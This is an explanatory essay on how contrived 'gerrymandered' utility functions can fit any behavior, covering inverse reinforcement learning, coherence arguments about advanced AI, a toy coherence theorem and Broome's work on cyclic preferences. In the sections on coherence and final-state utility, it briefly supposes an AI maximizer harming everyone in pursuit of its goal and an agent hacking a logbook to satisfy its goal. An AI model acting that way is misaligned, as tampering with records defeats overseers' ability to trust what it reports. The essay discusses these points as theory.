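# Ruling Out Gerrymandered Utility Functions When Inferring Preferences from Behavior

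## What is a gerrymandered utility function?

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use such functions to explain why an agent chose one option over others that scored lower. They can rarely observe the scores directly, so they infer a function from the agent's behavior. A *gerrymandered* utility function is one that fits the behavior only by drawing distinctions the agent does not care about. The word comes from electoral politics, where a party gerrymanders a district by drawing its border around whichever streets will win it the seat. With enough such distinctions, some utility function will fit any behavior, so a good fit is weak evidence that the function describes what the agent wants.

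### Nora's ten mornings

Suppose we want to infer what Nora wants from the hot drink she makes each morning. A bus goes past her kitchen window while she makes it. Over ten mornings she makes tea eight times and coffee twice. The bus number is divisible by seven on both coffee mornings (28 and 91) and on none of the tea mornings.

The ordinary explanation, called the slip explanation here, is that Nora prefers tea but sometimes reaches for the wrong jar when she is half asleep. The bus explanation is that she prefers tea unless the number on the bus is divisible by seven, in which case she prefers coffee. The restating explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she did, which was to drink tea on the first three mornings, coffee on the fourth, and so on.

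All of these explanations fit the record, but the contrived ones fit it better. If Nora slips one morning in five, the chance of this exact sequence of drinks is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.7 percent. The sequence is certain under the bus explanation, given the buses, and under the restating explanation. Anyone who ranked explanations by fit alone would therefore rank the sensible one last.

The match with the bus numbers is also weak evidence for the bus rule. There are 45 ways to pick two mornings out of ten, so if Nora slipped twice at random, the chance of both slips landing on the two sevens was 1 in 45. But a morning has thousands of other features, such as the color of the postman's socks or whether the song on the radio was in a minor key, and someone who looks afterwards will nearly always find one that picks out the two coffee mornings. The match would be stronger evidence if someone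 had proposed the bus rule before the ten mornings began.

The explanations part company as soon as anything new happens:

| Explanation | Bus 35 goes past tomorrow | Nora moves to a street without buses | A friend makes her drink on a bus-35 morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Probably tea | Mostly tea, now and then coffee | Should make tea |
| Bus | Coffee | Always tea | Should make coffee |
| Restating | No prediction | No prediction | No guidance |

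A friend who believes the slip explanation might also move the coffee jar to another shelf. If the bus explanation is true, this would inconvenience Nora. If the restating explanation is true, Nora has already had everything she wanted, and moving the jar before the fourth morning would have harmed her.

The bus explanation contains an *exception clause*, a condition added to a simple utility function to cover the cases it gets wrong. The explanation may be silly, but it can be tested, since one cup of tea on a bus-35 morning would refute it. A defender could always add another clause, such as "unless it is raining". The restating explanation uses a *restating reward*, which rewards the agent for doing whatever it does, so no behavior could refute it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives the general recipe: whatever the agent did, it could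 have a utility function that rates that history above any other. The line between the two is not sharp, because someone who keeps adding a clause for each morning that doesn't fit ends up with a list of what Nora did.

### Coffee after a bad night

A condition doesn't by itself make a utility function gerrymandered. If Nora had slept badly before both coffee mornings, "She prefers tea unless she slept badly" would fit her choices just as well as the bus clause does. It has the same grammar too, but hardly anyone would object to it. Economists often write down preferences of this kind. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) consider a diner who picks the entree when hungry and the appetizer when full, and they write her utility as u(c, s), where c is what she eats and s is how hungry she is.

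Bad sleep seems to change what a cup of coffee does for Nora, while the number on a bus doesn't. We judge this from what we know about caffeine, tiredness and people in general, rather than from the ten mornings, and we could be wrong in a particular case. If Nora and her daughter have a game in which sevens mean coffee, the bus clause is true. Whether a utility function is gerrymandered therefore depends on the agent, and we can't tell from the formula alone.

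The closest published example to Nora's is a gambler in Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, who chooses between bets on a fair coin. A bet written (85, 120) pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she takes (85, 120) over (120, 90), although (120, 90) pays $2.50 more on average. After three tails, she takes (120, 85) over (90, 120). When she has seen no earlier flips, she takes the bet with the higher average payoff from each pair. She may be committing the gambler's fallacy and thinking the other side is "due". Or she may know the odds and just like betting on tails after a run of heads, which the 2008 chapter calls a "wacky" set of preferences.

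The choice of reading affects what else an observer can learn. Suppose that after three heads she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who thinks she believes the gambler's fallacy can conclude that she likes oranges better, since she gives up a fruit to have oranges on the side she expects, but one who thinks her tastes shift with the coin cannot tell which fruit she likes better. The choice of reading also affects how to help her. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that if she is making a mistake, she would do better with slightly worse bets on a fresh coin, because she would choose well among them. A theorist who insists that she never errs can arrive at the same advice or the opposite by adding suitable assumptions about what she enjoys.

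### The vocabulary

AI researchers have standard terms for this. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as what is in the cupboard and how Nora slept, described in as much detail as the observer chooses. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as making tea. The *environment* consists of the possible states and actions, along with the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *policy* specifies the action she takes in each state or, in many treatments, the probability of each action. It covers states she has never been in, so ten mornings are only a sample of Nora's policy.

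A *reward function* is a utility function that pays out step by step. It gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the agent's total is the sum over time, often with later payments counting for a little less. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, this assumes that the worth of a whole sequence of events breaks down into payments for its steps. Utility functions in general need not work that way, because they can score a long sequence as a whole. If Nora wants no more than two coffees a week, a reward that depends only on this morning's drink cannot express it, while a utility function over whole weeks can. (So can a reward function, if the state includes a running count of the week's coffees. A good deal turns on what goes into the state.)

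Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for whatever turns what Nora wants into what she does, well or badly. The planner is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. All of her haste, forgetfulness and bias goes into p. An explanation of her behavior is then a *planner-reward pair*. In the slip explanation, R is simple (1 for tea, 0 for coffee) and p picks the worse drink one morning in five. The bus explanation pairs a flawless planner with a more complicated R. The restating explanation uses the reward function that Armstrong and Mindermann write as R_π, which gives 1 for the action that π prescribes in a state and 0 for any other action. A planner that simply picks the action with the largest immediate reward will then reproduce π, whatever π is.

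*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and the machine uses trial and error to learn a policy that collects a lot of it. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the inverse problem as inherently ill-posed, because more than one reward function may lead to the same optimal policy.

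### Where the contrivance gets in

An observer who describes outcomes only as "tea" and "coffee" cannot express the bus clause, which requires a finer description such as "coffee while a number 28 bus goes past". The observer is free to choose, among other things, how finely to describe outcomes, and makes that choice before looking at any data.

Banning details such as bus numbers from the description can exclude too much, though. A similar ban on sleep would remove the sensible condition along with the silly one. A milder rule leaves the bus number in and requires the reward to be the same in any two states that differ only in that number. This rule limits how the reward may vary between states, which is a separate freedom from what the description may include. Köszegi and Rabin rely on such a rule when they make what they call the "painfully reasonable" assumption that the gambler's preference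 for money does not depend on coin flips. They could not have removed the flips from the description, because her mistaken beliefs depend on them.

The observer can still choose what to assume about the planner, which turns Nora's preferences into actions. If Nora never errs, she must have wanted coffee both times she made it, and the observer has to look for an exception in her preferences that explains why. If the observer also describes her options only as tea or coffee, an error-free Nora who chooses each on some mornings must be indifferent between them, and her choosing tea more often must be due to chance. Allowing for errors makes it possible again that Nora likes tea and sometimes makes coffee by mistake, but the record fits equally well with a Nora who loathes tea and makes the drink she likes less four mornings out of five.

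*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with its counterpart in econometrics, where the usual model instead assumes that a person always picks the best option and an observer sees only part of the state. On that model, Nora had a reason for each coffee, but the record doesn't include it. The model gives the same formula for her choice probabilities as the one now common in IRL, where many researchers interpret the randomness as error. So the same probabilities can describe Nora whether she errs one morning in five or never.

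### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary prediction. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) sets out in full, uses an invented color word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is examined before some future time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence thus supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". But if all emeralds are grue, the first one dug up after t must be blue.

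Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't disqualify the word, because whether a definition needs a date depends on which words the speaker starts with. He introduced a partner word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen".

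The same trick works with Nora's drinks. Let a drink be *coftea* if it is tea on an ordinary morning or coffee on a multiple-of-seven morning, and let *teafee* be the reverse. Nora drank coftea ten times out of ten. In this vocabulary, she simply prefers coftea, while a preference for tea needs an exception clause. This makes it hard to reject the contrived explanation for being longer, because which explanation is longer depends on the vocabulary.

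Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in almost none, so when the two words lead to conflicting predictions, Goodman favors the one that uses "green", the better-entrenched word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this describes how people choose their words for prediction but does not give an ultimate justification for the choice.

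The parallel with preferences is only partial. Somebody can wait until t and look at an emerald, and a few more buses would likewise distinguish the bus explanation from the slip explanation. But no number of mornings will distinguish the Nora who likes tea and slips from the Nora who loathes tea and is perverse, because both make the same drinks with the same probabilities.

### Why the choice matters

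Someone who only wants to forecast Nora's next drink in the same kitchen can ignore most of this and extrapolate. Imitation learning, the main alternative to IRL, does roughly that by copying the policy without inferring its purpose. A machine that copied Nora faithfully would serve her coffee one morning in five. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward when the machine must outperform the human, work in new surroundings, or be interpretable.

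An irrelevant clause in a utility function does harm when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so the historical record held almost no evidence about what a lower tax would do. In their survey, Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what would happen under other rates. This method works only if the estimated preferences still hold when the tax changes. Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published use of IRL, in which researchers estimated Google Maps travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, enough to include many irrelevant details like bus numbers.

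Watching the agent in more than one setting helps. Demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine the reward, so a reward learned there may fail when the environment changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the environments in which a further demonstration would be most informative. However, the method takes the planner as given, assuming that the expert is optimal apart from randomness of a known strength. If the expert does worse than that, the error in the method's guarantee grows in proportion to the shortfall.

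Acting on someone's behalf is harder still, because even perfect prediction is not enough. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, describes a joke theory of physics in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity requires. An engineer who used this theory would still get all the right answers. With preferences, two theories can make the same predictions but call for different actions. A commenter under the essay gives the example of a heavy coffee drinker. Perhaps he wants every cup, or perhaps he would like to drink less but cannot wake up without it. Both accounts can predict the same behavior, but a machine acting on the first would keep serving him coffee, while a machine acting on the second would help him cut down. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to choose between the accounts, the machine's designers need *normative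 assumptions* about what counts as a goal and what counts as a mistake, which they cannot get from watching him drink.

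## Can every pattern of behavior be described as maximizing some utility function?

Any pattern of behavior can be described this way if the utility function may depend on anything. The restating explanation fitted Nora's ten mornings because it rewarded her for doing what she did, and the same kind of explanation works for a thermostat, a chess program or a rock rolling downhill. The proof takes only a few lines, but it is harder to find a restriction on utility functions that rules out these explanations without also excluding things that people really want.

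### Two constructions that fit anything

A *history* is everything that happens from beginning to end, including the agent's actions. Let h* be the history that actually took place, and define a utility function by

U(h*) = 1, and U(h) = 0 for every other history h.

In a deterministic world, the agent got a utility of 1, the highest value U can take, so the agent maximized U.

The agent still maximized its expected utility if the environment involves chance. An agent that acted differently at any point along h* would have made h* impossible, and one that acted the same way throughout would have been just as likely to produce h*. But this utility function doesn't let us predict what the agent would have done if events had gone otherwise, because every other history scores 0.

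The second construction covers those cases too. It starts from the agent's whole policy and pays out step by step:

R(h, a) = 1 if the policy prescribes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

This is a restating reward that uses the history so far in place of the current state. The policy collects T points over T steps. Any departure from it loses a point that the agent can never make up, because no step gives more than 1. So the policy is optimal even for a planner that looks ahead to the end.

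The construction needs a change if actions can end the game. Suppose the policy presses a stop button at step 3, collecting 3 points. An agent that doesn't press it but follows the policy for ten more steps collects 12. Setting the reward to zero after the first departure from the policy prevents this.

Randomness in the agent's own choices is harder to fit with a utility function. If Nora picks her drink at random, a utility function fits her choices only if she is indifferent between the drinks, and even then it doesn't explain how likely she is to pick each one.

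### What Shah used the result for

These constructions matter in AI safety because of *coherence arguments*, which hold that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will waste things it values. In one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples, a traveler pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, so she ends up where she began with $150 less. Yudkowsky argued that strong enough optimization would remove any such waste that humans could spot, so a very capable AI would look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people worry that a maximizer would pursue its goal even if doing so harmed everyone else.

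Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that being a maximizer does not imply having a goal in that sense. Every policy maximizes some utility function over histories, including the policy of a robot that only twitches. The traveler may prefer histories with round trips in them. As Steven Byrnes explains in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, if an agent may care about whole histories, no behavior proves that it is doing badly by its own standards. Shah did not conclude that AI is safe. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but he argued that this prediction rests on facts about how people build and train machines, which cannot be derived from a theorem about utility.

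Katja Grace (2021) replied that coherence can be compatible with every behavior and still make some behaviors more likely than others. A die weighted toward six can produce any sequence of rolls, but someone who knows about the weight will expect more sixes. This seems right, but to know which behavior is likely, we would also have to know which utility functions agents are likely to have, and we can't learn that from the coherence arguments alone.

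The complaint that such functions explain nothing is older than Shah's argument. In an online exchange from about 2011, one commenter argued that a utility function can describe anybody, although an irrational person's might have to include a strong desire to sneeze at 3:15:03 on a particular afternoon. A critic called this the "Texas sharpshooter utility function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. The critic objected that it makes no predictions, and that one might as well assign a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

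A utility function with only the values 0 and 1 can satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, contrary to the critic's second objection. The axioms require all the values in between, but gambles have those values. If h* is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, a 30 percent chance of h* has an expected utility of 0.3.

The defender admitted that the construction was trivial but thought this harmless. He argued that helping someone requires treating them as wanting something, and that a prior favoring simple functions would keep the sharpshooter functions from dominating. When the critic asked for a theorem, the defender offered only the informal observation that people mostly do things for comprehensible purposes.

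### When the claim has content

The standard theorem of expected utility, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, starts from a fixed set of outcomes. It concerns an agent's preferences between *lotteries*, which give each outcome a probability. If the preferences satisfy four axioms, some utility function on the outcomes has an expected value that the agent always maximizes:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
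- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixtures of A and C are better than B and others are worse.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse the preference between them.

With the outcomes fixed, these axioms exclude quite ordinary behavior. Suppose the outcomes are tea and coffee, and Nora would rather let a fair coin decide than have either drink for certain. The toss has an expected utility of ½u(tea) + ½u(coffee). This average cannot be higher than both u(tea) and u(coffee), so no utility function on drinks fits her. But if an outcome may include how she came by the drink, "tea after a toss" can be worth more than plain "tea", and the violation disappears. (Philosophers disagree about when such a redescription is legitimate.)

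In a deterministic world, every choice is between certainties, so continuity and independence impose no constraints. The axioms then require only that the agent can rank the outcomes without cycles. If the outcomes are whole histories, the agent lives through only one, so its behavior cannot reveal a cycle. To find one, we would have to offer Nora pairs of entire lives and ask which she would choose from each pair.

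Requiring utility to depend only on states, rather than whole histories, excludes no behavior until someone decides which details of a state to ignore. Richard Ngo considered this restriction in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He later lost confidence in the definitions he had used, though not in the broad argument. Under this restriction, the traveler seems to have paid $150 to return to a state she could have stayed in. But she is now older and remembers the trip, so her state is not quite the same, and the axioms allow her to care enormously about those differences.

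Ngo also argues that the rule would exclude preferences that seem reasonable. Suppose a novelist wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No one could tell from a snapshot of any single year whether she succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or forged.

Step-by-step rewards can be too narrow in the same way. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three paths. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to several walks that change level. None of these utilities looks irrational, but no fixed reward for each level can reproduce them all. With a fixed reward and a fixed discount rate, the value of jumping now determines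 the value of taking one more step along the high path and then making the same jump, but an agent's utilities over whole walks need not be linked in this way.

If we fix a reward on states in advance, we can measure how much the claim of optimality tells us. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) does this for an observer who knows the reward but not what the actions do, and who treats all possible environments as equally likely. The reward must differ between at least two states. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that always take the same action in a given state. If one policy is best in an environment, we can make any other policy best by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in each state where they differ. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of the environments, and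 learning which policy is best gives the observer n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. With three states and three actions, there are 27 policies, and the observer gains about 4.75 bits.

The swap works because the reward depends on where the agent ends up, not on which action took it there. A reward that just restates the policy depends on the action itself, so the policy is optimal in every environment, and learning that it is optimal for that reward would give us no information.

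### The toy coherence theorem

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, tries to make the claim that an agent maximizes utility informative through a different restriction, that utility depends only on the final state. The post considers a deterministic world that runs until time T. At each step, the agent sees the whole state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. If all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. The theorem is that some policies are optimal only in this trivial case.

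A traveler moves among three cities, X, Y and Z. Each day she can stay put or go to either of the others for free, and only her location on the last night matters. V[X, T], V[Y, T] and V[Z, T] are the values of ending in X, Y and Z.

| Policy | What optimality requires on the last day | Final values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | X is at least as good as Y and Z; so is Y compared with X and Z; so is Z compared with X and Y | Only equal ones |
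| Always go to X | X is at least as good as Y and Z | For example X = 1, Y = 0, Z = 0 |
| Go around from X to Y to Z to X | Y, Z and X must each be at least as good as the other two | Only equal ones |

The traveler who always stays put fails because she is willing to end up anywhere. She could go from X to Y but doesn't, so X must be at least as good as Y. She also doesn't go from Y to X when she could, so Y must be at least as good as X, which makes them equally good. The same reasoning applies to Z.

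A complete rule for the last day assigns one destination to each of the three cities, so there are 27 possible rules. The theorem excludes only the six that send the three cities to three different destinations. Under any other rule, at least one city is never a destination, and we can give that city a value of 0 and the rest a value of 1. The traveler can make any moves on earlier days, because she can still get anywhere on the last day. We also need to know her whole policy to apply the test. If we only watch her sit in Y for a week, we could conclude that she wants to be in Y.

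The general proof works backward from the end. The value of being in state S at time t is the best value she can reach from it:

V[S, t] = the maximum of V[S′, t+1] over all states S′ reachable from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose two states both allow a move to A or B at time t, and an optimal policy picks A from one and B from the other. The first choice requires V[A, t] ≥ V[B, t] and the second requires the reverse, so the two values are equal. If the policy ends in X after A and in Y after B, then V[A, t] = V[X, T] and V[B, t] = V[Y, T], so X and Y have the same final value.

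If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, all three must be equal, so if a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, only the trivial case is left. Otherwise, we can sort the final states into groups whose members must have equal values. The policy's remaining choices rank some groups above others, and this ranking has no cycles, because a cycle would have merged the groups in it. Numbering the groups in an order that respects the ranking gives a non-trivial set of values for which the policy is optimal.

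The proof infers from the choice of A over B that A is worth at least as much as B, and this step requires zero reward before the end. If moves can earn rewards of their own, the choice shows only that the reward for moving to A plus the value of A is at least as great as the same sum for B. For example, if the traveler earns 1 point each time she stays put and an extra 0.5 for ending in X, then leaving Y for X would lose her 1 point and gain her only 0.5, so staying put is optimal everywhere. Wentworth and Lorell call the zero-reward condition "load-bearing" for this reason.

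With these three cities, the loophole comes from rewarding *moves*. Suppose the reward depended only on the date and the city she was in. Every city is always reachable, so for staying put to be optimal in every city, each city would have to give at least as much reward as the other two on each date. The rewards would then be equal, and again trivial. On a map with fewer roads, rewarding her for being in a place along the way would leave more freedom in choosing the rewards.

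The theorem also tolerates small errors. If the policy comes within ε of the best achievable value, an inconsistent choice between A and B shows that their values differ by at most about ε. Uncertainty about the current state is a bigger problem. Wentworth and Lorell say it breaks the proof, because values for earlier states no longer make sense.

### Does the choice of outcomes do the work?

One commenter under Wentworth and Lorell's post described how he thought this debate usually goes. One person argues that any sufficiently intelligent machine will be a utility maximizer and that this is frightening. Another replies that anything can be modeled as a utility maximizer. The first then restricts utility to the sorts of resources people normally think about, and maximizers of those do look frightening. But the argument now depends on that restriction, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence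 would satisfy it. The commenter added that the toy theorem assumes values on outcomes from the start, whereas the usual theorems derive them from preferences.

One author replied that he had once favored the restriction to familiar resources, which was easy to defend because people will train machines to use those resources efficiently. But he now preferred to restrict utility by distance in time or space. For most systems, he argued, any utility function that fits their behavior mostly concerns details close to the system itself. A system that steers distant parts of the world, for instance by making and carrying out long-term plans, must behave as if it were maximizing a utility function over those distant parts. Restricting utility this way requires a notion of distance but no list of resources. The post compares rewards to electric charges. Someone who can put charges anywhere can produce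 any field, but only certain fields are possible in the empty space away from the charges.

The commenter was not satisfied. Take any system, he replied, find its effects on some distant region, and define the goal as whatever those effects turn out to be. The system now optimizes at a distance. (The argument then turned to whether such goals must have enormously long descriptions.)

Whether a policy counts as inconsistent also depends on what the state includes. Another commenter imagined a building with a front door and a side door, and two prize rooms that can be reached from either. A policy that picks room A after entering by the front door and room B after entering by the side door is inconsistent if only the rooms count. But if the state also records which door the agent used, reaching room A by the front door and reaching it by the side door are different final states, and a bonus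 for walking straight ahead can make the policy optimal. The theorem can only be used to show an inconsistency where two paths lead to the same state, and paths never merge if every state contains its own history. The reply was that this all looked correct.

Restricting utility to final states also allows Nora's bus clause, in the same way. If the final state is only the drink in her hand, no non-trivial utility function fits her. If it also includes the bus number, she chooses between coffee-with-28 and tea-with-28 one morning, and between coffee-with-27 and tea-with-27 another. She can't change the bus, so she never chooses inconsistently between the same two final states, and the utility function with the bus clause fits her choices. The restriction therefore excludes a reward for the act of choosing, but not contrived distinctions among the results. The slip explanation does worse here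 than the bus clause, because an optimal agent doesn't slip.

Requiring that states contain no records would not fit the real world, which is full of them, and at the level of physics the present may fix the entire past. A wish never to use one's little finger could in principle be restated as an extremely complicated wish about air molecules in 2050. Byrnes regards this as a technicality and suggests asking what the agent would do about the records. Suppose an agent cares about what a logbook will contain on some future date. If it can hack the logbook, it will, and it will look like an agent pursuing a goal about the future. If nobody can tamper with the logbook, Byrnes thinks it more helpful to describe the agent as caring about the history itself. This test separates the cases fairly well, but it requires knowing what the agent would do if it could tamper with the records, which observations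 of its past behavior may not show.

Restricting utility to distant outcomes also excludes some ordinary preferences. Byrnes gives the examples of someone who likes to tell people what is on his mind and someone who prefers to hold a fork in the left hand. Neither preference is a ranking of how the world will be at some later date. Nora's taste for tea is similar, since she wants to drink it this morning and may not care what difference it makes by the evening.

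## Which differences between outcomes may a rational preference depend on?

The most natural complaint about Nora's bus clause is that the number on a bus is no reason to want coffee. Limits on when or where an outcome occurs don't address this complaint. In his book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and his essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome argued that anyone who calls a set of preferences inconsistent must be prepared to make complaints of this kind, because otherwise no set of choices would ever count as inconsistent. His argument begins with people whose preferences seem to go in a circle but who seem sensible.

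### Preferences that go in a circle

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) introduces the problem with an example that the economist Amartya Sen gave in 1993. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will keep the one the guest leaves. Offered an orange and a big apple, the guest takes the big apple. Offered an orange and a small apple, he takes the orange. Offered both apples, he takes the small one to be polite. He seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one. No utility function on the fruits can fit these preferences, because it would have to assign the big apple a higher utility than itself.

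The cycle disappears if we describe the outcomes more fully. Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the host with the small one, but not if it leaves her with the orange. If we treat these as two outcomes, the guest ranks the polite big apple first and the rude big apple last. This redescription seems right because politeness is a familiar motive and helps us predict his other choices. For example, if the host couldn't eat apples, he would probably take the big one.

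Broome's own example is Maurice, whose preferences form a cycle. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) gives his reasons. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and he would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, since a trip to Rome is cultured. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

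Filipović shows that the same trick works for Herb, who is choosing between shares in three car makers and wants only a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, or Volkswagen when he could have Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Renault. In the table, ">" means "preferred to".

| Person | Cycle | Ranking after the split |
|---|---|---|
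| Guest | Big apple > orange > small apple > big apple | Big apple (orange refused) > orange > small apple > big apple (small apple refused) |
| Maurice | Home > Rome > mountaineering > home | Home (Rome refused) > Rome > mountaineering > home (mountaineering refused) |
| Herb | Fiat > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat | Fiat (Renault refused) > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat (Volkswagen refused) |

Herb's new ranking is as consistent as the guest's, although his preferences look silly. The same method can make anyone's choices satisfy transitivity. Suppose we label every option with the alternative the person refused. Maurice's three options become six outcomes, such as "home, Rome refused" and "Rome, home refused". Each of his three choices is then between two outcomes that appear in no other choice. Choices can violate transitivity only if they share outcomes, so his can't, whatever he picks. The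 same is true for n options, which give n(n − 1) labeled outcomes and half as many choices.

Broome called this the emptiness problem. Transitivity is supposed to be a requirement that people can violate, but nobody can violate it if outcomes can be split without limit. Splitting outcomes this way is a small version of the restating reward, because each outcome's description now includes the choice that led to it.

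### Broome's two remedies

Broome proposed two ways to stop the splitting:

- The *principle of individuation*: count two outcomes as different exactly when some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- The *rational requirement of indifference*: outcomes may differ in any respect, but if none of the differences makes a preference between two of them rational, a rational person must be indifferent between them.

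He regarded these as essentially the same condition, and he called a difference that makes a preference rational a *justifier*. If it is cowardly to stay at home instead of going mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier and may count the two ways of staying at home as different outcomes. If it isn't, they are either the same outcome or equally good, and his preferences are cyclic again.

Either remedy would rule out explaining Nora's choices by the number of the passing bus. Under the principle of individuation, coffee while a number 28 goes past is the same outcome as coffee while a number 27 goes past, so Nora chose coffee over tea on one morning and tea over coffee on another. Under the requirement of indifference, the two coffees are different outcomes, but she must be indifferent between them. Köszegi and Rabin impose a requirement of this kind when they assume that a gambler's preference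 for money does not depend on past coin flips. A bad night's sleep, unlike the bus number, plausibly gives Nora a reason to want coffee.

Broome aimed the argument at *Humeans*, who follow David Hume in holding that no single preference is irrational. Hume thought it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Extreme Humeans place no further limits on preferences, while moderate Humeans add that some sets of preferences are irrational together, for instance because they violate transitivity. Much of decision theory takes the moderate view, since its axioms restrict how preferences fit together but not their content.

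Broome thought a moderate Humean could accept neither remedy. If every preference is rational, then every difference between two outcomes makes a preference between them rational, even a difference in bus numbers. The principle of individuation then excludes nothing. The requirement of indifference would exclude something, but only by making a particular preference irrational, and a Humean denies that any preference is. So unless she gives up being a Humean, she must allow any pattern of preference among the options people can actually choose between, which is the extreme position.

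The weak point in Broome's position is his notion of a justifier. He tied it to goodness, so that a difference between outcomes counts if it changes how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this with a variation on the Maurice example, in which Maurice expects to spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat instead of a Volkswagen seems to be one too, but if it isn't, Maurice may fairly ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Filipović adds that the test seems circular, because we can't tell whether the outcome has become worse until we know whether Maurice may rationally distinguish it from the other one.

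The circle may be avoidable. Feeling silly all afternoon is unpleasant, and unpleasant feelings are an ordinary part of an outcome. By that standard, Herb may be rational if he really would be miserable owning Fiat shares after turning down Volkswagen. The difficulty is that an observer can always make up a feeling to fit the choices.

### Does the agent care about the difference?

James Dreier wanted to keep decision theory Humean, a view he said has very strong attractions in *Rational preference* (1996), and he looked for a test that would not require a list of approved reasons. Mamou reports that he suggested asking Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to home *because of* how the two options are related. By this test, Maurice's preferences are irrational if he hadn't noticed that they form a cycle, or noticed and didn't care.

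Dreier made this more precise using preferences that nobody could act on. After the split, transitivity requires Maurice to prefer home-with-Rome-refused to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is on offer, staying home means refusing mountaineering instead of Rome. But he can imagine staying home without being cowardly and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive even after the split. So transitivity still rules out some preferences, provided that imagined preferences count.

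Mamou replies with two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she loves skiing and has no fear of the mountains. She likes Rome even better, except that going there makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Yet she would rather ski than stay at home whatever the alternative was, so she fails the test that Maurice passed.

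A good answer is that Mamou has split the wrong outcome. For Mauricette, the trip to Rome changes with the alternative. If we split Rome instead of home, transitivity requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and objects that people would then have to check every such comparison before they could call themselves rational. Six labeled outcomes make 15 pairs, of which Maurice could face only three. That is a heavy burden, but it doesn't show that the test is incorrect.

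Alanis, the other counterexample, is like Mauricette except that she also prefers staying home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering, because she so enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome. She passes Maurice's test, although her homesickness in Rome is what makes her choices circular. Mamou concludes that passing is not enough to justify her preferences. A defender of Dreier could reply that the test only checks whether her preferences fit together, and they do. But a split can pass the test and still miss her real motive, which is a serious limitation for someone trying to learn what Alanis wants.

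Filipović argues that Herb also passes the test, even though his actual choices are still circular. We can easily suppose that Herb would prefer Fiat-with-Renault-refused to Volkswagen and that he has whatever other imaginary preferences the test requires.

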